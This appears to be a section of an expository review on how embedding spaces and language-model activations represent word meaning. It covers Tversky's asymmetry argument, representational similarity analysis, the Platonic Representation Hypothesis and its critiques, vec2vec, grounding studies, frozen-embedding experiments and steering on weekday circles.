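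### Asymmetry and the triangle inequality

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity cannot be a distance. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, whereas distance and cosine similarity are the same in both directions.

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, use "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle" to illustrate how word associations can break this rule. "Belt" goes with each of the other two, but an asteroid has nothing to do with a buckle. Angles obey the same rule as distances. If "belt" has a cosine of 0.8 with both words, it is 36.9° from each, so "asteroid" and "buckle" can be at most 73.7° apart and must have a cosine of at least 0.28. In a space of 300 dimensions,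 where two random vectors rarely have a cosine above 0.15, a value that high would mark the two words as clearly related.

Thomas Griffiths, Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in 2007 on latent semantic analysis, using records of the first word that people think of when given a cue. The records come from 6,000 people and 5,018 cues. For more than 85 per cent of the word pairs, one word brings the other to mind at least ten times as often as the reverse. Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the tests on word2vec and GloVe.

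To give the vectors a fair chance, they replaced cosine with a probability:

p(target | cue) = e^(target · cue) / Σ e^(word · cue)

The sum runs over all the words, so the probability can differ by direction. Suppose the dot product of "North Korea" and "China" is 2, which makes the numerator 7.4 in both directions. The sum for "North Korea" might be 15 if it has few strong associates, which gives "China" a probability of 0.49, while the sum for "China" might be 150 if it has many, which gives "North Korea" a probability of 0.05.

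This partly worked. The predicted asymmetries correlated with people's at 0.48 for the best GloVe vectors, but at no more than 0.20 for word2vec. The triangle inequality remained a problem. When two of the three pairs formed by three words were strongly associated, people often associated the third pair only weakly, but the third pair was never weak in the vectors. Simple co-occurrence counts did reproduce the human pattern, because "belt" can often occur near an astronomy word and a clothing word even if those two never occur near each other. So did a topic model, which describes a word by its probability in each of a number of topics and can give "belt" a high probability in both astronomy and clothing. Trained on about 8 million words of school reading, this model matched the asymmetries as well as GloVe did with 6 billion. The word statistics contain the human pattern, so the failure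 here comes from turning counts into points in a space.

How much this matters depends on how one interprets the evidence. Word association is not the same as similarity, and "asteroid" and "buckle" violate the triangle inequality because each is associated with a different sense of "belt". A language model gives "belt" different contextual embeddings in "asteroid belt" and "belt buckle", so the example involves four points, and the triangle inequality, which relates three, is not violated.

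Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, however. Tversky and Itamar Gati also found violations of the triangle inequality in people's judgements of other material. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) points out that the test needs an extra assumption, since adding a large enough constant to every distance always removes the violations. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it and keep the same order. Tversky and Gati therefore assumed that distances along a line add up, which rules out adding a constant. Anyone who rejects that assumption can keep the idea of a mental space, but must accept a less natural kind of distance.

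Asymmetry is harder to explain away, but it tells against distance as the measure and not against vectors. Tversky's own theory treats each thing as a set of features and computes

S(a, b) = θ f(features in common) − α f(features of a only) − β f(features of b only)

Suppose North Korea has 4 features that come to mind, China has 10, and they have 3 in common. With θ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and f counting features, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. A vector can record which features a thing has, so a system can compare vectors this way, and *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) builds networks that do.

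*Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) found that an asymmetric measure showed agreement between BERT and word-association data that cosine did not show. Language models' output probabilities are also not bound to be symmetric. The probability of "China" after a text about North Korea can differ from that of "North Korea" after a text about China. Tversky's objection to symmetric measures therefore applies fully only when researchers look up neighbours by cosine.

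### Whose concepts?

All these comparisons average over many people, whose concepts may differ slightly. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked whether embeddings can capture one person's understanding of a word. In their study, 125 people defined nine terms: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Each definition was 100 to 150 characters long, and a sentence-embedding model turned it into a vector.

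Definitions of more closely related things had more similar embeddings, even though the researchers had removed the opening words that named the thing. Two people's definitions of a rose had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for definitions of a rose and a flower and 0.33 for definitions of a rose and a jacket.

The participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their own idea of each thing. For "plant", the options were a tall oak in a wild forest and a small ornamental orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition in the embedding space. The predictions were right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the same people answered a question twice, they gave the same answer 89.3 per cent of the time, which sets the upper limit for the predictions' accuracy.

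Very little of that success came from using a person's own definition. Predictions based on somebody else's definition were right 60.6 per cent of the time, only 2.4 percentage points less often. Based on the published counts, always predicting the more popular of the two descriptions would have been right 72 per cent of the time, though that requires knowing which is more popular. In one question about clothing, 114 of 115 people chose the same description, and the embeddings predicted it for only 72 of them.

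The definitions may account for some of the shortfall. Durstewitz and Buehler note that people asked to define a word may give something like a dictionary entry and leave out what is too obvious to mention. Someone who pictures an oak on hearing "plant" may still write that a plant is a living thing that grows in soil, and an embedding of that sentence could not show that they had an oak in mind.

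## Comparison across models, senses and brains

Comparing two embedding spaces is harder than comparing a cosine similarity with a person's similarity rating. The first coordinate in one model has nothing to do with the first coordinate in another, and one model may use 768 numbers per word while another uses 4,096. Recordings of brain activity have different axes from either model. But researchers can measure the distances between items within each space and compare those distances across spaces.

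### Correlating two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes one set of items, makes a table of the distances between them in each space, and correlates the tables. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that such a table captures which distinctions a brain or a model emphasises. The method comes from neuroscience, where it made comparisons between species possible. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed people and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects, then compared the people's brain scans with recordings from the monkeys' neurons.

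Suppose one model gives each word two numbers and another gives it three:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| dog | (2, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| car | (6, 0) | (1, 8, 2) |
| bus | (6, 2) | (4, 7, 3) |

Four words make six pairs. The next step is to compute each pair's distance in both spaces and rank the distances from shortest to longest:

| Pair | First model | Rank | Second model | Rank |
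|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| car, bus | 2.0 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| dog, car | 4.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 4 |
| dog, bus | 4.5 | 4 | 5.9 | 3 |
| cat, car | 5.0 | 5 | 8.0 | 6 |
| cat, bus | 5.4 | 6 | 7.7 | 5 |

Four ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. For n pairs, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1). Here n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

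Four words are too few to tell whether that high score reflects real agreement or luck. There are 24 ways to match the first model's four words with the second model's. Swapping "car" and "bus" in the second model raises the score to 1, and one matching that pairs the animals with the vehicles also scores 0.89. With hundreds of words, a wrong matching rarely scores as well as the right one if the two spaces are alike.

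### What the score leaves open

Two models can produce the same distances from different properties. Suppose one model arranges mouse, cat, wolf and bear by size, at 1, 2, 5 and 9, and another arranges them by danger, at the same positions. All six distances agree, so the score is 1. Adding a cow reveals the difference, because the first model puts it near the bear and the second puts it near the mouse.

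Agreement can also come from similarities among the inputs themselves. Almost any network, even one with random weights, gives similar vectors to two nearly identical photographs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this can make random networks with completely different behaviour look alike, and proposes subtracting the part of the similarity that the inputs explain.

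Low scores are ambiguous too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks and found that two networks computing whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network computing something much simpler. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that networks can do the same job with different similarity tables, and that a network's table can drift if training continues. According to *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), RSA reliably tracks what networks compute only when something in training, such as a constraint on the size of the weights, forces a unique table.

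RSA therefore measures whether two spaces have the same layout for the chosen items. This matters for the philosophical proposal that two minds share a concept when it has the same position in both.

### Do models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

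Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. For one typical pair of models, the average overlap was 0.135, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 shared neighbours by chance.

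In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can appear more alike when they aren't. Larger models have longer vectors, and many similarity scores rise by chance when there are many coordinates and few items. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and with more pairs, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

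To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. If the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of the scores was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables of similarities, as RSA does, but depends mostly on the largest directions of variation. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and called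 this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same queries but enlarged the set searched from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between the vision and language models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the smaller set, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

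Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this collapse to the size of the collection. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, but less than a millionth of 15 million. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays about the same. But two language models, or two vision models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collection, so the collapse also reflects a real difference in how language and vision models arrange similar items.

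Longer captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between vision and language models had reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value between two vision models, but RSA had reached only 51 to 58 per cent. They say the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their results within single classes, where only details matter, fit this poorly, because RSA there reached 77 to 85 per cent of its value between two vision models, well above the figure for all the pictures together.

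The trend for more capable language models to overlap more with vision models is also in doubt. When Koepke and colleagues added recent language models, the overlap stopped rising with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, though it partly continued to rise with scores on predicting text.

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree largely because they test claims of different strength. Agreement on all distances is a stronger claim than agreement on neighbours, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. They also found that the correction for searching over layers can remove a trend. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the language model or at its end, corrected CKA still rose with the model's size, so convergence on overall distances remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation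 Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models also converge on relations at large scales, as measured by the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by two models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

Good evidence shows that models trained on pictures and models trained on text group things into similar broad categories. The clusters in a language model therefore reflect visible similarities among things as well as habits of writing. This doesn't decide between the thesaurus reading and the concept reading, because the people whose writing the model learned from could see the things they described.

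### Translating between spaces without paired examples

The embedding spaces of different text models are similar enough that a program can learn to translate embeddings from one model to another without being given the same text embedded by both. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a program, vec2vec. It receives a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, and learns the correspondence from the shapes of the two sets of points.

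The translator converts vectors from either model into a common space, and from there into the other model's space. Training imposes four requirements:

1. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
2. A vector sent into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
3. So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back again.
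4. Two texts that are similar in the first space should be equally similar after translation.

The first requirement alone isn't enough, because a translator could meet it while turning texts about cooking into realistic vectors for texts about football. The fourth penalises such a mix-up, which would usually distort the distances between topics. In one test, removing either the third or the fourth requirement reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

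Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating a text's embedding into the other model's space and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings there belonged to the same text. For models built on different underlying networks, the nearest embedding was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Average cosine would have been misleading, because for one pair of models vec2vec's translations had a cosine of 0.87 with the correct vectors and 95 per cent accuracy, while an older matching method had a cosine of 0.85 and got almost none right.

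Three of the models were built on the same network, BERT, and their spaces were already compatible. Leaving the vectors untranslated gave 99 to 100 per cent accuracy for pairs of these models, so their results are not evidence for or against convergence.

Jha and colleagues present the method as evidence of a structure that all text models share. They trained it on questions and passages from Wikipedia, and the results are weaker on other text. On medical records, accuracy for models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, ranged from almost 0 to 72 per cent, even though the test used only text. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

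The successes are still remarkable because they show that the agreement doesn't depend on a matching that somebody supplied. But they don't favour the concept reading. If word statistics determine the shape of an embedding space, as the theory of word2vec implies, models trained on similar text should have similarly shaped spaces, which a program should be able to line up. For some pairs of models, translation could also let someone who had only a stolen set of embeddings recover information about the content of up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails.

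### How context moves a word

A word's contextual embedding changes with the sentence, so two models could place words similarly but shift them differently when the context changes. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this with 23 language models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into prompts for something specific, such as the word's sensory properties or a typical situation. A word's displacement is its vector in one of these specific prompts minus its vector in the neutral prompt.

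The prompts moved words in different directions, and the main direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in displacements. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less, and concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones. These correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

The researchers then used one model to predict displacements in another. For example, if the displacement of "piano" in the first model has a similarity of 0.8 to that of "violin" and 0.2 to that of "tax", its predicted displacement in the second model is 0.8 times that of "violin" there plus 0.2 times that of "tax". Predictions made this way from hundreds of words were more accurate than versions with shuffled weights for all three target models, in both the direction and the relative size of the displacements. Unlike vec2vec, this procedure requires knowing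 which words correspond.

Models also arranged the words within a prompt in similar ways, with CKA above 0.7 for most pairs of models at most depths. Their arrangements were more similar to one another than to those of word2vec or GloVe, and scrambling which words went with which prompts reduced the similarity. Hu and colleagues infer that models share more than "distributional habit". The controls rule out an explanation based only on static word vectors. But language models learn from longer stretches of text than word2vec does, and from much of the same text as one another, so the similarity could come from more detailed information about how words are used. Hu and colleagues tested only English.

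### What text recovers of the senses

If language models learn about the world only through text, they should differ most from people on things that people learn with their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings come from two datasets, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and cover the senses, actions with parts of the body, and abstract qualities such as pleasantness.

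Models matched people best on the abstract qualities, less well on the senses, and worst on actions. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. But they can differ from text-only models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

The study examined ratings produced by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, not their embeddings, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university whose researchers led it. In this kind of test, the researcher gives a model roughly the same instructions as a human rater and asks for a number. A poor rating may mean that the model lacks the information, or that it has it but uses the scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later finding that training models on some of the human ratings substantially improves their sensory and motor ratings. So the original answers probably understated what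 a model can learn to report without a body.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such models as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. If a text-only model matches people, language must contain the necessary information, but the information may still be in the text even if the model fails.

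Abstract words show a different kind of gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychological experiments in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word, such as a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert for "art". In the first experiment, 21 language models each listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the properties into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations.

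For each category, the researchers correlated each model's shares with people's across the 293 words, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 for people. Larger models were not reliably better. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people. Their share of sensory properties was closer to people's, but the models often attached these properties to different words. The models were also more similar to one another than to people.

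The 0.97 is the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of people. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so two individuals would agree much less. Mistakes in sorting the properties can't explain the gap, because using human coders changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. The word list was translated from German, which might have lowered the models' scores, but the second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result, 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

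This test also used generated text. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words directly on 14 scales, including colour, touch and emotion, the best model's correlation with human ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. The low score therefore measures what models mention unprompted, and is poor evidence that their vectors lack sensory or emotional information. The researchers also found internal features related to the senses and to social matters in two Gemma models.

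### Speakers, listeners and models

When one person tells another a story, the listener's brain activity partly follows the speaker's. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used this effect to look for meanings that people share. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, to record the brain activity of one Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, and later of 22 people listening to them.

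Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 verbs and nouns from the stories on ten scales, such as movement, space, animacy and emotion. The researchers used each set of ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity as the words were spoken, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. To isolate meaning, they subtracted what the sounds alone could explain.

Every set of ratings predicted the listeners' activity better than random numbers did. The models' ratings did about as well as people's, but their geometry differed. For each set, the researchers worked out how strongly each of the ten scales linked different regions of the two brains, then used RSA to compare the resulting patterns. The GPT-4 models' patterns were closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5's was. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and social meaning, and the match for emotion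 did not improve with model size.

The "human" pattern here comes from people's ratings, so the comparison is between two ways of predicting brain activity. It doesn't directly show that a model's representation differs from the brain's. The study also depends on a single speaker, and its newest model, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025.

Like the studies of sensory meaning, this one tested numbers that models wrote in response to a prompt. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zada and colleagues (2024) in which embeddings captured the link between speakers' and listeners' brains better than descriptions of grammar or speech movements did. That result suggests embeddings are useful for predicting brain activity, but it doesn't show whether they organise animacy and emotion as people do.

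## Controlled experiments: changing the embeddings and the activations

Researchers change a model's vectors and observe what happens to find out what the model does with them, since comparing one space with another cannot show this. Some replace the static embeddings before training begins. Others alter the activations, the vectors a running model computes at each layer, including its contextual embeddings.

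### What the layers add to the first lookup

A language model looks up the same static embedding for "bank" in every sentence. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for money and one for water, and training has left "bank" at (1, 1), between its two senses. "River" is at (0, 2) and "loan" is at (2, 0), so "bank" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

When "bank" follows "river" in a sentence, each layer updates its vector in two steps:

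1. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The layer gives each token a share of the weight, which depends on how well a vector computed from that token matches one computed from "bank". If "river" gets 0.6 and "bank" itself gets 0.4, the layer adds 0.6 × (0, 2) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to the old vector and produces (1.4, 2.6).
2. A small network then processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. It can respond to the combination of "river" and "bank" with something that neither word supplied, such as mud or fishing.

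After the first step, "bank" has a cosine of 0.88 with "river" and 0.47 with "loan". Real layers transform the vectors before adding them and run many attention steps in parallel, but they also add their results to the existing vector.

Models such as Llama compute each token's vector using only the tokens up to that point, so the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect the word "river". The water sense has to appear in the vectors of later tokens.

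In 2024 Guy Kaplan and colleagues found that language models also reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. The models combine the pieces into one vector for the whole word at the position of the last piece, mostly in the early and middle layers. They do this even for arbitrary splits, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". When the researchers fed the combined vector back in as an input, the model treated it as the complete word.

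Some changes in a word's vector are unrelated to its meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took tens of thousands of short web excerpts ending in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. In the plane where Llama-3.1-8B arranges the weekdays in a circle, the vectors for one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. The text before the weekday shifted all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. If the same holds for "bank", a plot of its vectors from many sentences will exaggerate how much its meaning varies. Putting other words into the same sentences would separate the common shift from changes in meaning.

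### Training on embeddings without meaning

If the layers do so much, the static embeddings may not need to carry any meaning. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested this by replacing them with pictures of the tokens:

1. Draw the token's characters side by side and resize the drawing to a square, such as 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Treat the 1,024 pixels as a vector, and express it in terms of the main directions in which the drawings vary.
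3. Scale the vector to length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training.

Tokens in this space clustered by length. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Their errors on the training text fell almost exactly as fast as those of otherwise identical models with learned embeddings. Two of Bochkov's tokenizers averaged only 1.74 and 2.27 characters per token in English, compared with 4.15 for GPT-4's, so the layers had to build most words out of fragments.

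The MMLU results don't support Bochkov's claim that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. On this broad test of knowledge, one frozen model scored 22.29 per cent and its counterpart with learned embeddings scored 11.37. Bochkov suggests that learned embeddings have to represent both a token's form and its meaning, and that these two jobs interfere. But the questions have four options, so both models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Neither showed any knowledge, and the difference between their scores is not evidence about reasoning.

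The finding that the models learn at all is sounder. Spelling carries a little meaning, since "cat" and "cats" look alike, but when Bochkov used pictures of random noise instead, the model still learned, although 5 to 10 times more slowly.

The later experiments use a simpler code and support narrower conclusions. Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, numbered the tokens and wrote each number as 16 binary digits, repeated until the vector was long enough. Neighbours in this space are tokens whose numbers share most of their digits. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.36 with the codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings, over three training runs each. Runs of each kind varied by more than the gap between these averages, so neither method was clearly better.

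A difference did appear in larger models. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had learned embeddings, and the other four had variants of the fixed code. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | Learned embeddings | Four fixed-code models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible ending) | 25 | 57.8 | 51.4–53.3 |
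| PIQA (solve an everyday physical problem) | 50 | 72.7 | 70.5–71.5 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | near 0 | 47.7 | 42.3–44.5 |

The table of learned embeddings contained 5.6 per cent of its model's parameters. An extra layer in one fixed-code model made up most of that difference in size, but the model still did worse on these tests than the one with learned embeddings. Learned embeddings therefore seem to do more than add capacity, although with only one run of each model, the difference could be due to chance.

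These results count against the claim by Grindrod and Grindrod that language models require a lexical store, if that store means the static embeddings. A model can do without meaning in its input vectors because its layers can compute what it needs from an arbitrary label. The results don't show that ordinary models treat their static embeddings as arbitrary labels, and the lower scores suggest that they don't. The larger fixed-code models also still had a learned unembedding vector for every token, about 100 million numbers in all, and these vectors could serve as a lexical store at the output.

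### Training on interchangeable words

Ordinary training treats one token as correct at each position, even where several would do. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, gave nine existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a short course of extra training that rewarded any suitable word:

1. Pick out the nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single tokens. They make up about a quarter of the text.
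2. Take the model's 100 most likely tokens at each of these positions. Keep up to ten whose contextual embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.75 with that of the original word. In a second version, the model's instruction-following sibling chooses the words that would preserve the sentence's meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities the model gives to the original word and its substitutes, and use the negative logarithm of the total as the loss.

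Suppose the sentence is "This sticker can be placed here", and the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.10. The ordinary loss is −log 0.20 = 1.61, and reducing it lowers the probabilities of "attached" and "put". Reducing the new loss, −log(0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.80, raises all three.

After this training, the cosines between sentence embeddings agreed better with people's similarity ratings. The embeddings also did better on 14 of 15 tasks of classifying, clustering or ranking short texts, and tied on the other, a clustering task with a hierarchy of categories. The models answered more science and general-knowledge questions correctly, but did not improve on HellaSwag, PIQA or a third test of common sense. They predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better than before, but their perplexity over all tokens was about 1 to 2 points worse than after ordinary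 training on the same text.

Several controls suggest that the choice of words matters. Random sets of words produced smaller gains, and so did ordinary training on copies of the text with the substitutes written in. Ordinary training with more weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives improved the prediction of those words even more, but improved the match with people's ratings less.

The training probably didn't add new information about meaning to the models, because the sets came from each model's own predictions and so reflected information it already contained about which words were interchangeable. Using one such word per excerpt affected the similarity ratings nearly as much as using all of them, and a quarter of the excerpts worked nearly as well as the full set. This suggests that the training made existing information easier to read from the last layer, where Zhang and colleagues took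 their embeddings. A set such as "placed, attached, put" is also what a thesaurus entry contains, although here it depends on the sentence. The gains are therefore not evidence for the concept reading over the thesaurus reading.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Experiments on training show what a model can learn, but not how a trained model works. Finding a circle of weekdays inside a trained model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about adding days and 10 of 144 about adding months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 doesn't use the circles to answer these questions, though it may use them for something else.

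Researchers test for use with interventions, of which there are three main kinds:

- Moving the activation along a direction, which is called steering. The usual direction is the average activation for texts that express a concept minus the average for texts that don't. The researcher adds some multiple of it while the model writes.
- Swapping activations between two runs, which is called patching. Copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.
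- Setting a position, such as the point for Friday on the weekday circle, without taking anything from another run.

### Moving the weekdays round their circle

Engels and colleagues set positions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered about 60 per cent of the weekday questions and most of the month questions correctly. A typical prompt asked for the day two days from Monday. The experiment went as follows:

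1. Collect the activations at the weekday token and find the five directions in which they vary most.
2. Within those, fit the plane that best places day number a at the point (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)), so that the seven days are equally spaced round a circle.
3. Move the activation to another day's point in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts.
4. Check whether the model now favours the answer that fits the new day.

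In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle mostly determined the answer. This is good evidence that these models read the day from its position on the circle. But setting everything else to its average removed any other record of the day, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models normally rely on the circle.

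It also doesn't show how the model does the sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition rather than rotating round the circle. Given "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from swapping activations between calendar questions and plain sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The second kind of swap produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. Copying from questions whose answer was March also gave different numbers depending on whether the months added up to 3 or 15, although both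 are the same point on the circle of months.

The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but the answer's position on the calendar circle could not be read reliably at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the sum appeared on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. For months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, 28 of the network's units did much of the addition. The calendar circle therefore represents the day or month in the question, and later the answer, but the calculation in between doesn't follow the circle.

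### The space between Monday and Tuesday

If weekdays lie on a circle, the points between them might represent times such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this. "Very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely than any day.

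The geometry of a circle explains the difference. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday. It is only slightly closer to some days than to others. The midpoint along the curve is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday.

However, smooth changes in the answer don't prove that the points in between have a meaning. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then switched quickly to the next. They argue that steering near the output acts almost directly on the answer's probabilities, whereas steering early leaves more layers in which the model can settle on a day.

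They also tested whether the circle records the time of day. Clock times moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3° round the circle, about as much as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. They then had the model predict the hour in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to Thursday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, when it should have changed by about twelve hours if the circle were a continuous clock. A movement of the same size off the circle, along the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours.

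Prompts that left doubt between two days didn't produce vectors in the gaps between days either. As a prompt became less certain, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on the line to one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays favour that conclusion because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. The same test on colours might give a different result.

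### Steering with directions the model does not use

An intervention can change the output as predicted and still be misleading. The simplest case is at the last layer, where the score of a token is the dot product of the activation h with the token's unembedding vector u. Adding αu to the activation changes the score to

(h + αu) · u = h · u + α|u|²

so a large enough α will make the model write "Monday" in any context. This says nothing about how the model represents Monday when it works normally. Steering earlier in the model is a better test, but the later layers may still turn an artificial vector into the expected word by a route that ordinary text never takes.

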